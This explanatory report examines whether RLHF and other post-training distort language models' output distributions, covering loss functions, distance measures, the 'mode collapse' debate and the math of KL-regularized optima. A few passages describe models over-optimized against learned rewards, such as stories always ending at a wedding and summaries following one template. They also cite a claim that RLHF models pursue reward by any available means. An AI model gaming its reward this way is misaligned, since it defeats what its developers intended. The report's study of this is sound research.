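# Does RLHF make language models worse at reproducing real-world probability distributions?

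## What would it mean for a language model to reproduce a real-world distribution?

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a passage and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats. Developers build assistants such as ChatGPT in two phases. In pretraining, they fit the program to an enormous body of human writing, which produces a *base model*. In *post-training*, they turn the base model into a *post-trained model* that answers questions and follows instructions, also called an aligned, instruct, chat or instruction-tuned model. The best-known post-training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements about which of two answers is better.

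Many researchers claim that language models learn to reproduce real-world distributions in pretraining and that RLHF damages this ability. A distribution is a set of possible outcomes and the share of each, such as heads and tails for a coin, the answers to a survey question, or the ways people split money in an economic game. The claim matters because people already use language models as samplers. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) mentions simulated survey respondents, synthetic data and random choices among actions. In uses like these, no single answer is wrong, but the model can give answers in the wrong proportions.

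If 70% of people answer yes to a survey question and 30% answer no, that 70/30 split is the *target distribution* the model should reproduce. Whether it does depends on what we ask the model to do and how we measure the result.

### What pretraining rewards

During pretraining, the model's loss on each token of real text is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. This loss is zero when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. The average over all tokens is the cross-entropy loss.

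Suppose the survey question occurs many times in the training text, followed by "yes" in 70% of cases and "no" in the rest. If the model gives "yes" probability q, its average loss is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). This loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which requires 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q) and so q = 0.7. An overconfident model that gives "yes" probability 0.99 has almost no loss when "yes" follows, but its loss when "no" follows is so large that the average is 2.00 bits (using base-2 logarithms), compared with 0.88 bits at q = 0.7.

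The result holds for any number of outcomes. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) starts from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. The cross-entropy loss equals the KL divergence from the data to the model plus the entropy of the data, which training cannot change. Lowering the loss therefore moves the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the data.

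Those are frequencies in text, though, which may differ from frequencies in the world. If writers report heads more often than coins land heads, the loss is lowest when the model matches the writers' figure. The base model is the natural standard of comparison, but real base models also fall short of the optimum. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) compared the continuations that three families of open models produced with the continuations in their training text. The models' continuations varied less, even when each token was sampled directly from the model's unaltered probabilities. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) restates a mathematical bound under which a model with a low prediction loss can, in the worst case, still generate long passages with the wrong amount of randomness.

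### What post-training rewards

A model that predicts text well may still be a poor assistant, because the likely continuation of a question is often not a helpful answer. Developers use several methods to make such a model more helpful, and the methods reward different things.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) keeps the pretraining loss but trains the model on example answers that the developers have chosen. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same identity holds with the example answers as the target, so SFT still rewards the model for matching frequencies, but now those of the examples. If every example answers the survey question with "yes", the loss is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 100%.

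In *RLHF*, people compare pairs of outputs, and developers fit a *reward model*, a second network that predicts which output people would prefer. They then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Training usually starts from a model that has been through SFT, called the *reference model*, and a *KL penalty* lowers the score as the language model moves away from it. A coefficient β sets the size of the penalty, so a larger β keeps the language model closer to the reference model. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) pursues the same objective by training directly on the preferred and rejected outputs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

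*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces human preference with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. A survey answer or a coin flip has no correct answer to check. Arabi and colleagues argue more generally that a distribution is a property of many draws, while the standard rewards score each response by itself. Such a reward can't detect that a model has answered "yes" a hundred times out of a hundred. The KL penalty does compare whole distributions, but it compares the model's distribution with the reference model's, not with the real-world one.

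### Four abilities under one claim

*Prediction* means giving high probability to what somebody else wrote or chose. If 70% of respondents answer "yes" to a survey question, a good predictor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 just before the answer appears in a transcript. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) calls this world modeling and contrasts it with acting, which means producing coherent replies towards a goal.

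Even within prediction, a model can do better on individuals and worse on the population. Suppose a model has to predict each respondent's answer, given only that 70% say "yes" and 30% say "no". It is right 70% of the time if it always guesses "yes", but only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) if it guesses at random in those proportions. Always guessing "yes" therefore scores better on individuals but produces a population in which nobody says "no". *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on economic games and personality surveys, including the recent frontier models Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. General-purpose models came closer to the population's average but tended to understate the diversity of human responses, while models trained specially on behavioural data kept more of that diversity but often did worse on individuals. This comparison is not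 between base and post-trained models, so it provides no evidence about RLHF itself, but it does mean that a good score on individuals is weak evidence of a good score on populations, and vice versa.

*Sampling* means giving one answer per call so that, over many calls, the answers appear in the right proportions. *Description* means stating the proportions, in words or numbers, in a single reply. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o, a post-trained model from OpenAI, to choose between two options with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. It returned the more likely option in all 200 calls, but when asked to describe the distribution, it gave 70/30.

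*Calibration* is agreement between a model's probabilities and how often it is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. A language model's probability for an answer can be hard to find because the same answer can be worded in many ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) therefore samples many responses, groups them by meaning and uses the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence.

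A probability of 0.7 on the survey question reflects disagreement among people, which no amount of learning would remove. On a question about a capital city, it reflects missing information, and a better-informed model should move towards 100/0. Training that makes a model more certain can therefore be an improvement on the capital question, but the same change is an error on the survey question.

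A model can be good at describing a distribution but bad at sampling from it because the two tasks require different outputs. A description gives the whole distribution in one text, so a model that always gives its single best reply can write "70% yes, 30% no" every time and be exactly right. If the same model is asked for a single draw, it will answer "yes" every time. This makes the GPT-4o result less paradoxical, since training that rewards the best single reply suits description but doesn't help with sampling.

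Conversely, a model's probabilities can contain information that is missing from its answers. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) measured models' grammatical knowledge both directly from their probabilities and by asking for it in a prompt. The probabilities gave more accurate results in both base and post-trained models.

### Measuring the distance

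Three hypothetical models answer the earlier survey question. Model A always answers yes. Model B reverses the proportions, answering yes 30% of the time and no 70% of the time. Model C gives each answer half the time. Researchers in this area mostly use five measures, and the three models score differently on them.

*Entropy* measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the average of −log₂ of each outcome's probability, weighted by that probability. It is zero when one answer is certain and 1 bit for an even split between two. The target has an entropy of 0.88 bits.

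*Total variation (TV) distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities two distributions assign to each outcome. For Model A, it is (0.30 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.30, which means that 30% of the model's answers would have to change to match the right proportions. TV ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap.

*Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence* is the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their midpoint. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and at most 1 when measured in bits.

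*Perplexity* is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to real text. It is, in effect, the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. Lower is better, but even a perfect model of the survey scores 1.84 because the answers vary.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) starts by sorting a model's predictions into groups of similar confidence. In each group one takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers, then averages the gaps with larger groups counting for more. To apply it here, check each model's likelier answer against a respondent picked at random. Model A is 100% confident and right 70% of the time, a gap of 0.30. (Model C has no likelier answer; the table counts "yes" as its choice.)

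| Model | Yes/no | Entropy (bits) | TV distance | JS divergence (bits) | Perplexity | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect match | 70/30 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 | 1.84 | 0 |
| A | 100/0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.17 | infinite | 0.30 |
| B | 30/70 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 2.59 | 0.40 |
| C | 50/50 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 2.00 | 0.20 |

Model B has exactly the target's entropy but the largest TV distance from the target of the three models. Model C varies too much but comes closest to the target. A model can therefore have the right amount of variety and the wrong distribution, so a study that reports only diversity cannot establish whether a model reproduces the target distribution. Model A shows *mode collapse*, the concentration of outputs on one or a few answers where many are possible. Model B is wrong without any collapse. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes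 coverage of the valid answers from alignment with a target distribution. It treats *steerability*, how far instructions or examples in the prompt can move a model to a different distribution, as a separate property.

The measures also rank the two bad models differently. Model A scores better than Model B on TV distance but worse on JS divergence and perplexity, because both heavily penalize a model for giving zero probability to an answer that people give. Model A's perplexity becomes infinite the first time a person answers "no".

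ECE matches TV distance in the table only because there is a single question with two answers. If half of a survey's questions split 90/10 and half split 50/50, a model could give 70/30 on all of them. Its confidence would be 70% and its top answer would be right 70% of the time, so its ECE would be zero, yet its distribution would be off by a TV distance of 0.20 on every question. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about a simpler calibration measure of their own. A model that gives every possible text the same probability passes it, even though that distribution reflects nothing about the language.

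To apply any of these measures, we first have to extract a distribution from the model, and the choice of method can reverse the conclusion. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) asked post-trained models to reproduce the opinions of demographic groups and extracted the distributions in three ways. GPT-4's average TV distance was 0.55 when they used the probabilities of the answer tokens, 0.28 when the model wrote out a run of 30 sampled answers, and 0.23 when it stated percentages. Giving every option an equal share would have scored 0.36, so GPT-4 did worse than an uninformed guess by the first method and clearly better by the other two. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) reports that stated percentages and token probabilities disagreed about the most likely answer on a large fraction of questions, so the methods differ in more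 than how flat a distribution they produce.

### The same prompt sets two different tasks

Most of the evidence about RLHF compares a base model with the finished model that developers made from it. This comparison covers all of post-training, not just RLHF. It also gives the two models different tasks, even when the prompt is the same. A base model continues a document, so after "Do you support the proposal? Yes or no?" it might produce an answer, the next question on the form, or a paragraph about the survey's method. A post-trained model treats the same words as a request from a user and replies.

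The usual remedy is to give the base model worked examples, so that an answer becomes the natural continuation. Jang and colleagues gave their base models three question-and-answer pairs and gave the post-trained models the ordinary chat format with no examples. On five target distributions, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, had a mean TV distance of 0.203, and the post-trained version had 0.540. Part of that difference could come from the prompts, and in a separate run they gave the post-trained model the base model's format. Its distance fell to 0.459, compared with 0.198 for the base model, so roughly three quarters of the gap remained when both models had the same prompt format. The remaining gap comes from the models' different weights, but it can't be attributed to RLHF in particular, because Qwen2.5's post-training has several stages and includes DPO.

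Using the same prompt for both models also isn't neutral, because it takes the post-trained model out of the format it was built for. Sorensen and colleagues tried each post-trained model in the base model's format and in two chat-style formats, then reported results from whichever worked best. This favours the post-trained model, so the evidence is more convincing if that model still does worse.

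Base models have the opposite mismatch: they do worse when asked a question than when their probabilities are read directly, and the gap is largest for small models. In the grammar tests of *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, the difference in accuracy between the two methods, in the languages with the most training data, was 0.473 for the 1-billion-parameter base version of Google's Gemma 3 and 0.070 for the 27-billion-parameter one. A study that asks a small base model plain questions may therefore mostly be measuring its failure to recognize them as questions.

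## Where did the claim come from, and was the first evidence about RLHF?

The claim that RLHF damages a model's distributions became popular through a 2022 blog post about a model that OpenAI had not trained with RLHF, as the post's author soon learned. Earlier that year, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* had announced that InstructGPT, a family of post-trained models, was now the default on its API, the service that gives outside developers access to its models. The API also showed the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, so anyone could compare these models with davinci, the original base version of GPT-3.

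In November 2022 a researcher writing under the name janus published such a comparison, *Mysteries of mode collapse*, on the forum LessWrong. Its original title ended with "due to RLHF". The term "mode collapse" came from generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator that often produces only a few kinds of picture. The post did much to establish the term for language models.

### A favourite random number

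janus gave both models a request for a random integer between 0 and 100, followed by the opening words of an answer, and read off the probabilities of the next token. If all the integers were equally likely, each would get about 1%. Davinci's probabilities were fairly even, with a slight preference for 42. The InstructGPT model text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. Across other prompts its favourite was usually 97, 33 or 42, and it gave that favourite a probability of roughly 10% to 70%.

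The two models' rankings of the numbers appeared to be unrelated. If post-training had only exaggerated the base model's existing preferences, 42 should have ranked first.

An even spread may not be the right target here, because people asked for a random number also have favourites, and a good predictor of their answers would reproduce them. janus therefore tried prompts in which the speaker only reports the roll of a fair die. Text-davinci-002 still gave uneven probabilities, this time favouring the highest number. When the prompt imitated a Python programming session, the model produced a fairly flat distribution and did better than davinci, but this worked much less well when janus put the same code inside a chat. The bias therefore depended heavily on the format of the prompt.

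Some readers suggested that the model was just running at a lower *temperature*. Sampling at temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and then rescales them to add up to 1, so values above 1 flatten the distribution. janus raised the temperature on another prompt, "are bugs real?", to which text-davinci-002 nearly always replied that there is no one answer. At 1.4 little changed, and at 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense.

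Raising the temperature can't single out the reasonable alternatives, which are less probable than the top token but more probable than the nonsensical ones, because it adjusts all tokens by the same rule. A token that is 99 times as probable as its nearest rival at a temperature of 1 is still about 27 times as probable at 1.4, and 11 times at 1.9. Meanwhile, the thousands of tokens that make no sense in context, each with a tiny probability, together gain enough to make the text incoherent.

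### Stories that always end the same way

The post's other examples concern whole passages. janus changed words in the middle of the answer about bugs and let text-davinci-002 continue from there. The new text was usually consistent with the change but still returned to the original conclusion, that each individual must decide whether bugs are real. In one case the last sentence matched the original word for word. janus called such endings *attractors* and found none like them in the base model, even at low temperatures.

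A similar thing happened with a story narrated by a lawyer for LaMDA, a Google chatbot. The lawyer kept walking out of the meeting just as the plot was starting. OpenAI's training examples probably included many evasive answers to controversial questions, which could explain the reply about bugs, but few stories like this one. janus concluded that the narrowing had spread beyond the kinds of text used in post-training.

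One case came from Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF. As janus retells it, he and his colleagues at OpenAI accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model that scored text for positive sentiment. Whatever opening they gave it, the story ended up at a wedding party. Usually the plot led there plausibly, but at least once the model ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

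This is a second-hand anecdote, and the reward measured cheerfulness, not which of two answers people preferred. The choice of reward probably explains why the model settled on one ending. A wedding scores well on sentiment after any opening, whereas the best reply to an instruction depends on the instruction. The example does show that reinforcement learning against a learned reward can destroy variety if it goes on long enough. But it is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which developers try to stop well before that point.

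janus also pointed to samples from OpenAI's earlier research on summarization, where the reward model did come from human feedback. The researchers there had over-optimized a model against it, and the summaries all followed one peculiar template, down to recurring misspellings such as "postponees". Of all the examples in the post, this one has the best claim to be about RLHF itself, though again only about an extreme dose of it.

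### The correction

Within about two weeks, janus added a correction to the top of the post saying that, according to several credible sources, OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. janus had discussed the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had objected.

The mistake was easy to make because OpenAI's InstructGPT paper described RLHF, and the models on the API were also called InstructGPT. A side note in OpenAI's announcement said that the API models used a "similar but slightly different" method, but gave no details. OpenAI later disclosed that this method, which it called FeedME, was supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that human labelers had scored 7 out of 7.

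FeedME therefore uses human ratings, but it has no reward model and no reinforcement learning. Like any supervised fine-tuning, it can still produce a collapsed model if the examples are narrow. If labelers gave top ratings to one style of answer, or if the models that wrote the samples already tended to answer 97, text-davinci-002 would have learned to reproduce that pattern.

The latter possibility leaves an indirect role for RLHF. An OpenAI researcher said that the samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few from base models, if any. If some of those earlier models had been through RLHF and had collapsed, FeedME would have copied the collapse. OpenAI didn't say how it had trained them, so outsiders couldn't check. The post's main experiments support a claim about post-training as a whole, and they suggest that the specific stage responsible is supervised fine-tuning.

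### Testing a model that did have RLHF

Soon after the post appeared, OpenAI released text-davinci-003, which did go through RLHF. In March 2023, another researcher at Conjecture, the AI safety company where janus had done the original work, published a reply after trying some of the same prompts on the new model and finding that the preference for 97 was gone.

| Model | Training | Response to the "random integer" prompt |
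|---|---|---|
| davinci | pretraining only | fairly even, slight preference for 42 |
| code-davinci-002 | pretraining only, with additional data | much like davinci |
| text-davinci-002 | FeedME | concentrated on 97 |
| text-davinci-003 | RLHF | no collapse to 97 |

The reply compared the models' entropy on four prompts, two from the original post and two new ones that imitated computer sessions, and found that the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy. On another prompt, which asked for a number "uniformly at random" between 1 and 100, the base model had the lowest entropy of the three models tested. Entropy is a reasonable measure for that prompt because the target is a uniform distribution, which has the highest possible entropy.

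The researcher also reran the story about LaMDA's lawyer on davinci. Somebody left in six of the first ten completions, and three of the other four just repeated themselves. The six departures suggest that leaving was simply a likely continuation of that story, but the researcher ran the test at a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model more repetitive.

These experiments refute the idea that RLHF inevitably makes a model collapse on 97. They can't support much more than that, for several reasons:

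- The reply used only a handful of prompts, nearly all of them about random numbers, and text-davinci-002's favourite had already been shown to vary from prompt to prompt.
- The API didn't return probabilities for every token, so the researcher could only bound the entropy from above by assuming that the missing probability was spread evenly.
- The first version of the reply used davinci as the base model. Commenters pointed out that text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 both came from code-davinci-002, and the researcher redid the main comparison with that model.
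- On the prompt where the base model had the lowest entropy, text-davinci-002 seemed not to answer with a number in the range at all. The researcher accepted that this weakened the result.

The test also didn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning, and perhaps FeedME, on text-davinci-003 before RLHF, but the intermediate model wasn't available. The comparison soon became harder to repeat because OpenAI was withdrawing code-davinci-002 from the API.

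The reply concluded only that the phenomenon was less clear-cut than many forum users believed, and that there was no strong argument that RLHF should cause more collapse than other fine-tuning. It based this partly on the KL penalty, an argument that *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) rejects for common training settings. It also acknowledged that OpenAI's new report on GPT-4 showed overly confident probabilities after RLHF. A participant in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) had likewise judged that the difference between text-davinci-002's supervised tuning and text-davinci-003's RLHF was real but modest.

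### Does token entropy measure the right thing?

One commenter on the reply thought it had measured the wrong thing. He wrote that anyone who asked text-davinci-003 for more than a few poems would notice how similar they were. In his experience, its poems were more alike than those of text-davinci-002, which were more alike than davinci's. On the random numbers, text-davinci-002 also looked worse than davinci, but text-davinci-003 looked better than text-davinci-002.

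Both observations could be correct. Next-token entropy measures how many ways there are to continue a sentence, but stories with different wording can end the same way. In the wedding-party case, each story could have its own characters, jokes and wording, so that every token was about as uncertain as in normal fiction. The entropy of the *ending* would still be close to zero, because the ending was always a wedding. Detecting this requires sampling whole texts and comparing what they are about.

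The commenter suggested doing so with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and should be close together for similar texts. The researcher replied that he had already tried this with OpenAI's embedding model and had given up because it placed clearly similar completions far apart. He agreed that the phenomenon was hard to measure and said he hadn't meant to claim that the original observations were wrong. The poetry evidence was one experienced user's impression, without a count or a blind comparison.

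### Why a skewed random number worried alignment researchers

Few people need a language model to pick numbers, but the post drew attention because janus and others working on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) had hoped to use base models as predictors.

janus had earlier proposed calling them *simulators*. On this view, a base model doesn't have the goals of the characters in its text, any more than the laws of physics have the goals of the people who obey them. The prompt describes a situation, and sampling from the model produces one way in which it could plausibly continue. Pretraining scores each prediction against text that already exists and never scores the consequences of what the model writes, so it gives the model no direct incentive to steer events. A researcher might then get useful work from a powerful model by describing the right situation, such as a group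 of careful scientists working on a hard problem, and sampling what comes next.

The plan depends on the model's probabilities. If a model gives nearly all its probability to one continuation and almost none to others that fit the prompt equally well, its samples no longer show what would plausibly happen. janus wondered whether it still made sense to call text-davinci-002's outputs probabilities.

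*Take 13: RLHF bad, conditioning good*, a post from an advent-calendar series on alignment, responded to this worry by proposing an alternative. Developers would collect human ratings of many texts, write each rating at the start of its text, and train the model to predict the result in the ordinary way. Users would then begin a prompt with a high rating to get a good answer. The post argued that RLHF tends to eliminate variation that affects the reward, while the conditioned model is still trained to reproduce the whole range of highly rated text. Asking for a high rating that people regularly achieve also leaves less room to exploit the raters' biases than pursuing the highest possible score. The post admitted that conditioning gives the model a harder task and that performance tends to be worse.

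A commenter objected that a similar method, FeedME, had already trained a model to imitate highly rated text, and that it produced text-davinci-002, the model whose collapse people had blamed on RLHF. The post's author suggested that fine-tuning a model on its own rated outputs might amount to a step of reinforcement learning. The commenter saw no reason to believe this except a wish to save the original hunch, and thought that too much fine-tuning of any kind was a more likely cause.

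The objection to the proposal is serious, but the two methods differ. FeedME discards everything below the top score, while conditioning keeps the poorly rated text and trains the model to distinguish it from better-rated text. Nobody in the exchange could cite a measurement of output variety in a language model trained by conditioning.

Other participants questioned whether the loss of variety was a problem. If the model's evidence makes a claim 80% likely, an assistant should answer "probably" every time a user asks whether it is true, rather than "yes" in 80% of conversations and "no" in the rest. They argued that OpenAI had made the better product for most customers and should also offer the base model to those who wanted a simulator.

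Some sources continued to attribute the behavior to RLHF after the correction. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* used the wedding parties as weak evidence that RLHF produces models that pursue reward by any available means. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on gwern.net, calls the loss of diversity a side effect of "preference-learning approaches like RLHF", though it also mentions instruction-tuning. It includes generating random numbers and simulating diverse populations among the abilities that models lose. In 2024, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* still described the reduced diversity of post-trained models as a "well-known anecdotal observation", and set out to measure how much of it each stage of training causes.

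## Why would preference training change a model's probabilities?

Preference training gives a model a new objective, and the distribution that best meets it usually differs from the one the model learned in pretraining. For RLHF with a KL penalty, this distribution has an exact formula, so we can calculate what perfect training would do to a 70/30 split in survey answers before looking at any experiments.

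### The objective and its optimum

Take a single prompt. Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives to a response y, π_ref(y) the reference model's probability for it, and r(y) its reward. RLHF looks for the distribution π that maximizes

average of r(y) under π − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the KL divergence is the average, again under π, of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)). With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

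Without the second term, the best distribution puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, because any probability on a second-best response lowers the average reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

To find the optimum with the penalty, put both terms under one average, so that the objective is the average of r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Since r(y) is the same as β ln exp(r(y)/β), we can move the reward inside the logarithm. The objective becomes −β times the average of ln[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]. The quantities π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, so we divide them by their sum, Z, to get a proper distribution:

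π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective now equals β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). Z doesn't depend on π, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens when π equals π*. This is an old result in statistics, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a version of the proof.

In this report, a larger β always means a stronger tie to the reference model, but notation varies between papers. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) leaves the KL term unweighted and divides the reward by a constant c, which has the same effect as β. In statistical physics, β conventionally means the inverse of this quantity, so a larger β gives a more concentrated distribution.

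### What happens to a 70/30 answer

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z and leaves the odds:

π*(yes)/π*(no) = π_ref(yes)/π_ref(no) × exp((r(yes) − r(no))/β)

If the reference model splits 70/30 between two answers, the odds are 7 to 3, or 2.33. Training multiplies these odds by a factor that depends only on the difference in reward between the two answers, divided by β.

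| Reward advantage of "yes" | β | Odds multiplied by | Optimum (yes/no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1 | 70/30 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 86/14 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.72 | 86/14 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.998/0.002 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.37 | 46/54 |

Equal rewards leave the model's probabilities unchanged, and a higher reward for the minority answer can flatten the distribution or reverse it. But the ratio between two answers' probabilities changes exponentially with the reward gap divided by β, so when β is small compared with the gap, the answer with the higher reward gets nearly all the probability.

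A reward gap of 1 reflects a moderate preference among raters. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers one response to another is 1/(1 + exp(−gap)). With a gap of 1, raters prefer "yes" in 73% of comparisons. At β = 0.1, the resulting model answers "no" about once in 51,000 draws.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with an even closer vote, in which 51% of raters prefer one of two responses. If nothing restrains the training, the best model gives that response every time. With a KL penalty and a reference model that favours neither response, the formula gives the preferred response a probability of 51% at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01.

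If the reference model favours one response, even β = 1 doesn't reproduce the raters' split, because the optimum multiplies the raters' odds by the reference model's. When both lean 70/30 towards "yes", the result is 84/16. Xiao and colleagues use the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case, where the reference model gives one response almost no probability and training can't raise it, whatever the raters prefer. In their experiments with two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model very often gave nearly all the probability to one of two sampled responses. They suspect this is partly because the responses differed in length, since every additional token lowers a text's probability. A large gap between two particular texts doesn't necessarily mean a large gap between the opinions they express, because each opinion could be worded in thousands of ways.

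Success in that work means agreeing with the raters, which isn't the same as matching the world, because the raters aren't asked how many people in the population would say "yes". RLHF would correct a reference model that was wrong about a survey only if the reward for each answer equalled β ln(target/reference), plus a constant shared by all the answers. Such rewards exist if the reference model gives some probability to every answer that occurs in the target distribution, but there is no reason to expect judgements of helpfulness to produce them.

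### The optimum as a Bayesian update

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. Training the model then amounts to *variational inference*, a search among the distributions a network can represent for the one closest to the posterior.

The penalty coefficient β controls how strongly the evidence changes the model's probabilities. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 has the same effect as observing the same evidence ten times, because exp(r/0.1) equals exp(r) raised to the tenth power. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a very weak penalty as equivalent to taking the evidence as absolute truth, and a strong one as producing only a modest update.

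On this view, a KL penalty makes training fit a whole distribution rather than search for a single best text. Korbak and colleagues think this explains why RLHF models stay fluent and varied. Training can go wrong either because developers specify the wrong posterior or because they specify the right one and fail to reach it.

The interpretation is mathematically sound, but it doesn't mean that the posterior will be spread out. An update can follow Bayes' rule exactly and still move the probabilities from 70/30 to 99.998/0.002. Strong evidence concentrates any posterior, as it should when the question has a true answer. But on a survey question, we want to know how many people give each answer, and the evidence is about which reply is better.

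Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account doesn't explain a pattern Anthropic researchers had observed during RLHF, in which the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The account also gives developers little guidance on choosing β.

### When collapse is the right answer to the objective

If the posterior is concentrated, a model that collapses has done what its objective rewards. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues make this their central argument in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025; ICLR 2026). They ask what training would produce with unlimited computing power, good data and perfect optimization, and find that under common settings it would produce a distribution with a single peak.

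When the penalty for departing from the reference model is weak, even a small difference in reward can make one response far more probable than another. If the reference model assigns two responses equal probability, their rewards differ by 0.1, and the penalty coefficient β is 0.001, a reportedly common value, then the optimal model makes the higher-reward response more than 10^43 times as probable as the other. Better optimization would bring the trained model closer to this ratio.

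A test of the formula used a small artificial problem with two good answers. The first had a reward of 0.75 and the second had a reward of 1, but the reference model gave the second a much lower probability. The formula predicts that the optimum switches from the first answer to the second when β falls below about 0.132. In the simulation, the switch occurred between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

The other setting is equal rewards with unequal reference probabilities, which is common in RLVR because every correct solution scores 1. The odds between two correct solutions then stay the same as in the reference model, at any β. This is ideal for reproducing a real-world distribution, because a 70/30 split stays 70/30. GX-Chen and colleagues count it as a failure of diversity because they want every good answer to have a high probability, and the rescaled rewards they propose would make the split 50/50.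 Only the result about unequal rewards supports the claim that RLHF damages a model's distributions.

GX-Chen and colleagues also show that the shape of the target distribution matters more than the type of KL divergence used in training, which undermines the popular explanation based on RLHF's use of *reverse KL*. Textbooks call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and its mirror image, *forward KL*, "mass-covering". That description holds when the model is too simple to match its target and can fit only part of it. A flexible model can match a target with several peaks under either divergence.

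*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) disputes the view that the divergence is secondary, calling it a neglected key to the loss of diversity in RLVR. The survey example suggests that a different divergence can make the distortion much milder at low β but doesn't remove it. With a forward KL penalty and a reward gap of 1, GX-Chen and colleagues' formula for the optimum gives 84/16 at β = 1, close to the 86/14 of the usual penalty. At β = 0.1 it gives 97/3, so "no" keeps a share that would still show up in a few hundred samples.

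### Raters who like familiar text

Preference training is less likely to distort a model's probabilities when answers earn equal rewards. But Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) that even equally good answers rarely do, because people prefer text that feels familiar. They call this *typicality bias* and connect it to findings in psychology, such as that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure and to judge statements as more truthful when they are easy to process.

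They use a base model's log-probability as the measure of familiarity and write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y),

plus noise, where r_true is how good the response really is and α is the strength of the bias. If we put this into the formula for the optimum, the extra term combines with the reference probability:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

Any positive α raises the reference distribution to a power above 1. Among responses of equal true quality, this works like sampling at a temperature below 1, making likely responses more likely and unlikely ones less likely.

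The estimates of α come from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the response to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 with that of GLM 4.5.

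If α = 0.57 is accurate, a 70/30 split between two survey answers of equal true quality becomes 79/21 at β = 1 and 99.7/0.3 at β = 0.1.

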